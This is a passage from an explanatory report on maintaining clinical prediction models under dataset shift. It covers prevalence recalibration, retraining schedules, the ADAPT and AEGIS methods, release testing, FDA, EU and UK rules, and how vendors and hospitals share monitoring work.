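A team can combine these responses, for example by limiting a model's use while it collects outcomes for recalibration. After an abrupt shift, the *dashi* paper recommends restricting or freezing automated use until the model is safe again. It suggests periodic recalibration and retraining for gradual shifts, and recalibration that follows the season for seasonal ones.

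Changing the alert threshold is quick but leaves the predicted risks wrong. If every predicted risk is double the true one, raising the threshold from 10% to 20% restores the intended alerts. But a doctor still sees "30%" for a patient whose true risk is 15%.

A model that has become less accurate can still help patients, so suspending it can harm them. In the invented hospital hit by an epidemic, pausing the sepsis alerts removed 203 false alerts and 45 correct ones. Suppose each false alert takes ten minutes to check, and one in 15 correct alerts prevents a death. The pause then frees about 34 hours of staff time, but three more patients die. It is justified only if staff can use those hours to prevent more harm than those deaths, or if the false alerts themselves injure patients, for instance through unnecessary drugs.

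*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) tested a rule for choosing between recalibration and retraining on 1.35 million loans. The rule does nothing if the inputs have hardly changed. After a moderate change it recalibrates the model if calibration is poor, and after a large change it retrains. Compared with retraining every year, the rule cut retraining-related costs by about 73%, assuming retraining costs five times as much as recalibration, and lowered discrimination only slightly.

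The rule would be dangerous in a hospital because it calls for no action when the inputs look stable, even if a new drug has made every prediction too high. It also calls for retraining after a large change in inputs, even if the model still works well. A hospital should let measured performance trigger the response where it can. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study by Davis and colleagues that did this for a model of kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, one retraining and two recalibrations kept the model well calibrated, while the original version overestimated risk.

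### Recalibrating for a new prevalence

Pure label shift multiplies every patient's odds by a factor k, which is 0.184 in the earlier example of prevalence falling from 10% to 2%. A predicted risk p therefore becomes

new p = k·p ÷ (k·p + 1 − p)

A prediction of 30% has odds of 30:70, or 0.429. Multiplying by k, which is 0.184, gives odds of 0.079, or a risk of 7.3%. In a logistic regression, this is the same as adding log k, or −1.69, to the intercept. If the team has recent outcomes, it can estimate the intercept change directly from them.

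The correction carries over any error the model already had, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the error stays the same size in log odds. If the patient's old risk was really 40%, the new risk is 10.9%, not 7.3%.

*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that developers need the same correction when they train a model on a sample with extra cases of a rare disease. Differences between hospitals can also require it. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts enlarged coronary arteries in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The complication occurred in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou, so the researchers recalibrated the intercept. If the gap came from label shift alone, the odds would differ by a factor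 of about 4.4. But if one hospital received sicker children, a single factor might not correct the whole gap.

The formula fails under concept shift. In a hypothetical example, a model correctly predicts the risk of a winter infection for 1,000 patients. A new vaccine then protects most people but not those with weakened immune systems.

| | Patients | Old risk | True new risk | Risk after the correction |
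|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened immunity | 50 | 30% | 30% | 7.3% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 8.9% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Total infections | | 100 | 20 | 20.5 |

The total is almost right, so a team that checked only that would approve the correction. If doctors give preventive drugs to patients with a predicted risk above 10%, the 50 most vulnerable patients would stop getting them, although 15 will fall ill. The team can catch the error by checking who was infected. Patients with weakened immunity made up 15% of infections before the vaccine and 75% afterwards, whereas label shift would have left that share unchanged.

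Software can also estimate a new prevalence before outcomes arrive. It starts with a guess at the prevalence, uses it to correct all the predictions, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found this method hard to beat if the predictions are well calibrated first. Modern neural networks' predictions often are not well calibrated.

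But the method assumes label shift and cannot check that assumption. In the epidemic example, the virus raised the share of patients with a sepsis alert from 18% to 24.8%, while 7% had sepsis throughout. Given only the alerts, and the model's earlier sensitivity and false positive rate, the method would estimate a prevalence of

(0.248 − 0.145) ÷ (0.643 − 0.145) ≈ 21%

It would then raise patients' predicted risks just when an alert had become weaker evidence of sepsis.

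### Retraining with old data and scarce new outcomes

Before retraining a model that no longer ranks patients correctly, the team has to decide how much old data to keep. Recent data reflects current care, but there is less of it. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared suicide-risk models at Mass General Brigham trained on the current year alone with models trained on all years so far. Including the earlier years raised the average AUROC from 0.763 to 0.800 on new patients from the current year.

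Old data can harm a model if the meaning of a code or laboratory value has since changed. The team should first repair such inputs or leave out the years before the change. It can then train models on, say, one, three and ten years of data and compare them on the latest months, which are kept out of training.

Retraining can also make a model worse at something it used to do well, as the Toronto researchers found when they trained theirs for too long on new patients. Ong and colleagues had a model that outlined blood vessels at the back of the eye. It worked on healthy eyes but failed on eyes with macular degeneration, which distorts the tissue. They had to retrain it on diseased eyes without making it perform worse on healthy ones. According to *TRACE* (2026), a retrained model's performance on the original hospital's patients can change unpredictably even under pure covariate shift. The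 team should mix old cases into the new training data and also test every new version on earlier patients.

A narrower update may work better than full retraining. For the insurance model, Singh and colleagues compared full retraining with an update that adjusted the model only for the subgroup and demographic inputs that SHIFT had identified. The AUROC rose from 0.692 to 0.730 with full retraining and to 0.748 with the narrower update. The 95% confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so the narrower update's advantage is uncertain.

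The number of new outcomes often determines which response to choose. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) studied a model that uses 14 survey answers to estimate whether a US school student attempted suicide in the past year. They trained it on the 2015 survey and applied it to four later ones, up to 2023. Its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four later surveys.

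The researchers then updated the model with different numbers of new outcomes. With 250, which would include only about 25 suicide attempts, refitting the whole model lowered the median AUROC by 0.036 to 0.043. Recalibrating the intercept did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions. Recalibration met the researchers' standard for close calibration 76% to 88% of the time with 1,000 outcomes, and 92% to 100% with 2,000. A hospital with a rarer outcome would need more patients to get as many events. The study used anonymous surveys and past attempts, so it is better evidence about sample size than about predicting suicide attempts in a clinic.

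When nobody has time to label new cases, the old model's outputs can serve as labels for training a new one. Ong and colleagues did this for a model that outlined the retina badly on scans from an older device. They trained a "student" model on the original model's outlines while adding random changes to the images, and the student's outlines were accurate in the example they show. The student can also learn the original model's mistakes, so experts still need to check a sample. Real outcomes can be misleading labels too, if staff acted on the old model's alerts and changed what happened to patients.

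Evidence on how often to retrain is mixed. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated different retraining schedules on past visits. Without retraining, the Brier score was 0.123 and the calibration intercept, ideally 0, was 0.321. Weekly retraining improved them to 0.113 and 0.034. The intercept improved more, but recalibration alone might have corrected it. Ma and colleagues also cite a study by Simon and others in which a suicide-risk model stayed accurate over about 13.1 million later visits, and rebuilding it each year gave no consistent advantage.

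### Causal design before a shift

Developers can also prepare a model for changes that have not happened yet. Butler and colleagues propose four stages. Developers first define the prediction and the places where hospitals will use it. They then draw a causal diagram that marks what may differ between those places. Next, they check whether enough stable inputs remain and whether the hospital has the resources to update the model. Finally, they choose a method that suits the diagram.

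For example, a model predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years, using a blood marker and whether the patient takes the drug donepezil. In a clinic that prescribes donepezil only for advanced symptoms, a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is near. A model trained there would overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug early. Developers can spot this problem before release by drawing a diagram with an arrow from "clinic policy" to "prescription". They could then drop the prescription as an input, which would make the model less accurate at the first clinic but safer to use at others.

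The direction of the arrows in the causal diagram also affects the choice of response. Under label shift, a model that diagnoses a disease from its symptoms needs only the prevalence correction. If the shift changes how the disease produces a symptom, developers can no longer rely on that symptom. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that real diagrams are often wrong or incomplete, and that unstable inputs can still be useful. They work through example cases but do not test whether the framework produces better models.

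### ADAPT and suicide risk

ADAPT, the method that Xiong and colleagues introduced in their suicide-risk study, prepares for future shifts without a causal diagram. It assumes that the near future will resemble a mixture of the past and the present:

1. Developers fit a separate regression model to each past year and to the current one.
2. They form weighted averages of these models' coefficients, and keep those that still predict well in current patients whose data they held back.
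3. They choose the model whose error is smallest under the worst case among those averages.

In an invented example, the coefficient for a diagnosis was 0.4 in one earlier year and 0.9 in another, and is 0.7 now. Averages of these coefficients below 0.6 predict badly in current patients, so the plausible range is 0.6 to 0.9. If errors in either direction do equal harm, choosing 0.75 minimizes the worst-case harm. The worst-case training of the prostate cancer policy uses the same principle, but ADAPT takes its range of possible changes from real history. It needs only the coefficients from earlier years, so hospitals don't have to share old patient records.

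Xiong and colleagues tested it on patients with a mental-health diagnosis, predicting a recorded suicide attempt within a year. They trained all the models on data from Mass General Brigham (MGB) and also tested them at Duke University's health system. "Pooled" is an ordinary regression on all years so far. TransGLM uses data from past years that resemble the current one, and maximin optimizes for the worst case across all years.

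| Method | MGB, same year | Duke, same year | MGB in 2020, older models | Duke in 2020, older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.881 | 0.800 |
| Pooled | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.850 | 0.770 |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.799 | 0.829 | 0.758 |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.749 | 0.808 | 0.730 |

*Mean AUROC.*

ADAPT ranked first in every column, including at a health system that supplied none of the training data. Its performance also declined more slowly over time than the pooled model's. The researchers measured this decline as the share of the AUROC above 0.5 that an older model loses compared with one trained in the test year. At MGB, ADAPT lost 2.57% after two years and 7.65% after eight, while the pooled model lost 5.14% and 12.1%. From an AUROC of 0.80, the eight-year losses mean a fall to about 0.78 with ADAPT and 0.76 with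 pooling.

The gain is consistent but modest, and Xiong and colleagues showed it only for ranking patients by risk, which is what AUROC measures. They trained the models on 20 controls for every case, so a clinic would need to correct the predicted risks for prevalence before using them. The outcome came from diagnosis codes, which changed in 2015, and nobody used the models to care for patients. The researchers say that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would require other strategies.

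### Special methods against ordinary training

The same table gives reason to doubt methods meant to produce models that work everywhere. TransGLM was about as good as ordinary pooled regression, and maximin was worse than every other method in every column. Maximin's performance fell only 5.16% after eight years at MGB, less than ADAPT's, but it started so low that this stability was of little use.

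Other evidence is mixed. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) tested methods that look for patterns common to old and new patients. One test moved models between US regions, and the other moved them from 2012–2021 records to later ones. The methods did better than ordinary training, but two of the simplest, DANN and DAL, did only slightly better. A team considering such a method should therefore compare it with ordinary training on all suitable data, followed by local recalibration. The method's extra complexity is hard to justify unless it performs better on recent local patients.

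### Foundation models for health records

A foundation model for health records learns general patterns from the records of many patients. It turns each new patient's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a hospital can train a small prediction model on these embeddings and its own patients' outcomes. In principle, the hospital then needs fewer local outcomes for training.

*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) supports this idea. Its model, EHR-FM, predicted new diagnoses at Stanford after training on a handful of local patients with and without each diagnosis. It outperformed CLMBR, a model of similar size trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients, at almost every number of local examples. But more than 20% of the medical codes did not match at first, and the researchers aligned them before the test, so the result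 depends on careful mapping as well as on the model.

Moving a model to another country was harder. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, used a version of CLMBR to predict length of stay for 81,371 admissions to a hospital in Pavia, Italy. They used local data to train prediction models on its embeddings and on simple counts of each patient's codes. The best model with embeddings explained 70.5% of the variation in stay (on a logarithmic scale) across the whole hospital. Much of that may come from differences between departments, since the median stay was 2 days in surgery and 22 in rehabilitation. Within rehabilitation, the embeddings explained 33% and the simple counts 36%. In oncology, the figures were 16% and 17%.

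Code translation was again a limitation. The researchers could translate 98% of the Italian diagnosis codes into ones the model recognised, but only 69% of laboratory codes and 36% of drug codes. The simple counts from earlier admissions also left out codes that had no translation, so a local model with access to every code might have done even better. Because the study pooled admissions from 2012 to 2025 and split patients at random, it tested a move between countries but not change over time. A hospital would need to train on earlier years and test on later ones to find out how well the embeddings withstand that change.

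## Releasing an updated model and deciding who monitors it

A recalibrated or retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces. Before it affects patients, the team needs to know how it differs from the old model and what would make them switch back. Someone also has to monitor it after release, but vendors and hospitals each have only part of the information needed.

### From candidate to release

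Before testing the updated model, the team freezes its parameters, input mappings, rules for filling in missing data and alert threshold. If someone changes the threshold after testing, the results come from a different model than the one released.

Both versions then score the same past patients. Recent patients show whether the update fixes the problem, and older ones show whether the model has lost something it used to do well. The team repeats the comparison for each important subgroup. It should set beforehand the largest loss it will accept, δ, and release the candidate only if

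lower limit of the confidence interval for (new − old) ≥ −δ

In an invented example, δ is 3 percentage points of sensitivity. Of 400 patients with sepsis, the old version catches 320 and the new one catches 316, including 300 patients that both catch. The new version's sensitivity is 1 point lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 points lower to 1.9 points higher. It fails because the interval includes losses of more than 3 points. With four times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would run from 2.5 points lower to 0.5 points higher, and the new version would pass. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of test when a team has fewer than about 500 patients.

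The updated model next runs silently alongside the version in use. This can expose faults in live data connections that tests on old records would miss. It also shows which patients would gain or lose an alert. Two versions might each flag 100 of 1,000 patients but agree on only 70 of them. Clinicians can then review the 60 patients flagged by only one version.

The hospital also needs numerical thresholds for switching back to the old version. It might switch back if alerts per 100 patients rise by half, if an important input is missing for more than 5% of patients, or if reviewers judge fewer than 15% of the first 200 alerts correct. Switching back isn't always safe. For example, if the hospital updated the model because its laboratory had changed a test, the old version will process the new results incorrectly. The team should therefore keep the old version running silently to measure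 how it performs on current patients.

The last step is to record what changed and why, the dates of the training data, the test results, who approved the release and when each site switched. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework, keeps such change logs in a registry that also allows earlier versions to be restored. A log of individual predictions, such as MedLog, lets investigators match each patient's score to the model version that produced it.

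### How acceptable updates add up to a bad model

Suppose a hospital updates a model every month and accepts any version whose sensitivity is at most 1 percentage point below the previous version's. A model that started at 85% sensitivity could fall to 73% after a year, even though every update passed.

Comparing each candidate with the first approved version prevents this, but the hospital can still lose later improvements. If sensitivity has risen from 85% to 92%, a version at 84% would still pass. The team needs both comparisons, but the second should use the best version so far instead of the first approved one.

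Reusing one test set causes a different error. If 20 candidates all have a true sensitivity of 80% and are tested on the same 200 patients with the disease, each measured sensitivity will typically be off by about 3 points. If these sampling errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 85% on average, and the team would report an improvement that doesn't exist. Real candidates misclassify many of the same patients, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. A second test set that the team uses only on the final candidate gives a fairer estimate.

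An old test set also becomes less relevant, because if a new drug makes a model outdated, the model will still do well on patients treated before the drug was introduced. The fixed set is useful for comparing versions over the years, but every release also needs a test on recent patients.

### AEGIS: four release decisions and a separate alarm

AEGIS, developed mainly at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet and published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, turns such rules into software. For every candidate, it works down a list of conditions and stops at the first one that applies. These are the main rules from its test on a sepsis model:

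| Decision on the candidate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% on a fixed test set |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below the first approved version's |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | 30% to 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or a fairness or explainability check raises a concern |
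| Approve | None of the above |

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use has a sensitivity on the newest patients that is below 65% or well below its result on the fixed set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. "Approve" with an alarm means that the new version is ready and the old one may be failing. "Reject" with an alarm is the worst combination, because the hospital has no version it can trust and must find patients with sepsis in another way.

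Afdideh and colleagues used public intensive-care records of 20,336 patients from one hospital, setting aside 4,067 as the fixed test set. They approved a first version and retrained it ten times. The first five updates used ordinary new patients, and AEGIS approved them all. The researchers designed the other five to trigger particular decisions:

- Mixing in patients from a second hospital shifted 41% of the inputs and led to conditional approval.
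- In the next round, sensitivity was 70.2%, compared with 72.3% for the first version, and the candidate went to clinical review.
- A batch of 100 patients with wildly distorted values led to approval with an alarm.
- A clean batch led to approval.
- A batch of 25,000 patients with corrupted values and labels cut sensitivity to 42.8% and led to rejection with an alarm.

This shows that the software can produce every decision, but not that the decisions are good. In the third case, the candidate's sensitivity was 69.7%, 2.6 points below the first version's and lower than that of the candidate AEGIS had just sent for review. By the rules in the table, it should have gone to review too. A comparison with simpler rule sets later in the paper suggests that AEGIS ignores this check when the alarm goes off, but the printed rules include no such exception. Replacing a failing model quickly can be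 sensible, but a hospital should make that decision openly.

Rejecting a model also did not remove the data that had made it worse. In the experiment, every batch joined the training pool even when the model was rejected, so corrupted records made up about half of the pool after the last round. A hospital needs to be able to restore earlier training data as well as earlier models.

The researchers also tested the input monitor on a real difference by comparing batches from the first hospital with batches from the second. At the 30% threshold, it flagged none of the second hospital's batches of 100 patients, 11% of batches of 200 and all batches of 500. It raised no false alarms in 100 batches of each size, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Like other scores based on p-values, the monitor's score rises with the number of patients. For the same two hospitals, the average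 share of shifted inputs rose from 4% with 25 patients to 54% with 1,000. Even 54% is far below the 90% needed to trigger the alarm, so moving to another hospital would trigger it only if sensitivity also fell. AEGIS does not measure concept shift directly.

### The brain tumour test

The second test used software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. Its score, from 0 to 1, measures how much its outlines overlap with experts' outlines. The fixed test set contained 200 patients scanned after treatment. In this test, AEGIS could only approve or reject, and a candidate had to beat the last approved version. AEGIS rejected two early versions trained on few patients and then approved five, the last with a score of 0.742. As the researchers added more scans from before surgery, the score fell, and AEGIS rejected the next five versions.

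Afdideh and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if AEGIS had tolerated a loss of 0.019.

| Round | Score | Compared with 0.742 every time | Compared with the last approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.723 | Approve | Approve |
| 9 | 0.714 | Reject | Approve |
| 10 | 0.706 | Reject | Approve |
| 11 | 0.707 | Reject | Approve |
| 12 | 0.698 | Reject | Approve |

With the moving comparison, five consecutive approved updates would have lowered the score by a total of 0.044, more than twice the loss allowed in any one update.

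The rejected versions were not clearly worse for patients. The fixed test set contained no scans from before surgery, and the score on incoming batches of those scans rose from 0.836 in round 6 to 0.931 in round 11, although the later batches may have been easier. A hospital that mainly scans patients before surgery might still have preferred a rejected version, and testing on the fixed set could not have shown that. The scores also varied so much between patients that the first drop, from 0.742 to 0.723, could be due to chance.

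Both tests used past data. Afdideh and colleagues call all their thresholds illustrative, and they did not measure how much staff time the system needs.

### Approval for future changes

In the United States, a manufacturer that changes an approved device may need to apply to the FDA again. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes the agency has reviewed in advance. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers all three main routes to market: 510(k), for devices similar to one already on sale; De Novo, for new types of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices.

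Under the FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, a plan has three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain and evaluate the model, and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks.

For example, a plan for a sepsis model might allow yearly retraining on the same inputs, provided sensitivity stays within 2 points of the original. The manufacturer could then release each version that meets this limit without submitting a new application. If the device was for adults, the manufacturer could not use the plan to extend it to children, because changes must stay within the device's intended use, as Healthcare Dive explains. The guidance also includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical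 Devices*).

A plan suits foreseeable changes such as recalibration. It is less useful in the first weeks of an epidemic, because nobody knew in advance what the update would have to do. It also doesn't require anyone to update a model that has deteriorated.

### The rules in December 2026

Change control plans are voluntary in the US. FDA slides describe them as "an optional mechanism", and the guidance on them is not binding. Separate guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been in draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a marketed device under Section 522 of the federal device law. But according to the Paragon Health Institute, a policy think tank, the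 agency has said that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much.

Manufacturers must also report certain adverse events, but gradual deterioration doesn't count as one. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, which concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness. These rules don't cover some clinical software, because US law excludes certain functions from the definition of a device.

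The European Union has no direct equivalent of the US plan, but its Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and evaluate data on devices in use. They must do so under a surveillance plan that forms part of the device's technical file (*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, 2026). The EU's AI Act adds monitoring requirements for high-risk systems, with its own transition deadlines. Article 43(4) lets manufacturers document planned changes in advance so that these don't trigger a new assessment under the Act. Afdideh and colleagues warn that what counts as a "substantial modification" remains unclear, and that the device regulation still applies in full.

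Outsiders may not know which European devices to examine. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, describes a study of 1,546 software entries in the EU's device database. The researchers found 386 products with documented AI functions, but only 28 of these were recognisable as AI from the database alone.

In the UK, a developer must show that a device performs as intended throughout its life. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of a working group hosted by the UK regulator, the MHRA. The group recommends judging drift by its speed, size, cause and effect on patients, and sees change control plans as one way to manage it. This expert advice does not create new duties. US and UK officials were still working on suitable frameworks for generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA,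 MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### Who should monitor

The case for making vendors responsible for monitoring is that they control the model. A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial model or inspect its parameters. A vendor with many customers could also pool their results to detect small changes sooner.

But the vendor often can't see what went wrong. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a retrospective test of breast-screening AI in which a software update to the mammography equipment tripled the share of women recalled for more tests, although the AI had not changed. The screening service would know when the update happened, but the AI's vendor might not. Hospitals also hold the outcome and treatment records needed to distinguish a failing model from one whose alerts are preventing deaths.

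The vendor and the hospital therefore need each other to do this work, and a contract should set out who does what. The vendor can give notice of every new version, supply its test results and keep the old version available. The hospital can supply outcomes and report changes in laboratories, scanners, codes and treatments. The contract should also name the person at each organisation who can suspend the model, because otherwise each organisation may wait for the other to act while the alerts continue.

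Available evidence suggests monitoring is often missing. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release. It describes current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. The 9% is only a rough guide to how many tools are monitored, because manufacturers may monitor a product without such a plan or fail to carry out the plan they have.

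*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use, none of which described a formal system for continuing oversight by clinicians. The article's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live is too strong, because the studies may not have mentioned systems that existed. The sample is also small, and the article describes the review second-hand.

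Staff time is a plausible reason for the gap. If each model needed two 10-minute checks a week, as at the Mayo Clinic, a hospital with 50 models would spend about 17 hours a week on them, not counting time spent investigating problems. If the hospital also reviewed 200 alerts per model every three months, at 10 minutes per chart, it would need nearly four more full-time staff. A small hospital can't do this for every model, so it has to monitor only those that could do the most harm, share the work with other hospitals or use fewer models.

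### When the vendor changes the language model

Many generative AI products run on another company's language model. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that this company may update the model after the product's release. The answers may then change even though the hospital sees the same product name and screen. Mondaq notes that device makers often know little about such a model's training data or design, which makes it hard to trace an error to its source.

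In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. The paper sets no requirements, but it suggests repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of output and watching for declining performance. Monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own model (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The paper also raises the possibility that the underlying model's supplier could file technical information with the FDA. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

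Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that existing quality rules leave a gap. A design change after release triggers new checks, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change. Lenz adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which Lenz says it has been reluctant to do in practice. The agency received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

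*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, an AI agent built into an electronic health record system. Its developers test each candidate version on a full set of benchmark cases before release, and use clinicians' feedback on the live version to decide what to change next. Testing before release protects patients from a change in the underlying model only if the developers know about the change or can keep the old model until testing is finished.

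A hospital should ask for a fixed model version and advance notice of any replacement. It can keep a private set of local cases with agreed answers and test the model on them before each switch, and also on a schedule in case the model changes without notice. It needs to run each case several times, because answers vary even without an update. Passing gives only limited reassurance, since a version that makes no serious errors in 100 cases could still make them in up to about 3% of similar ones. Clinicians should therefore also review a sample of real answers after the switch.
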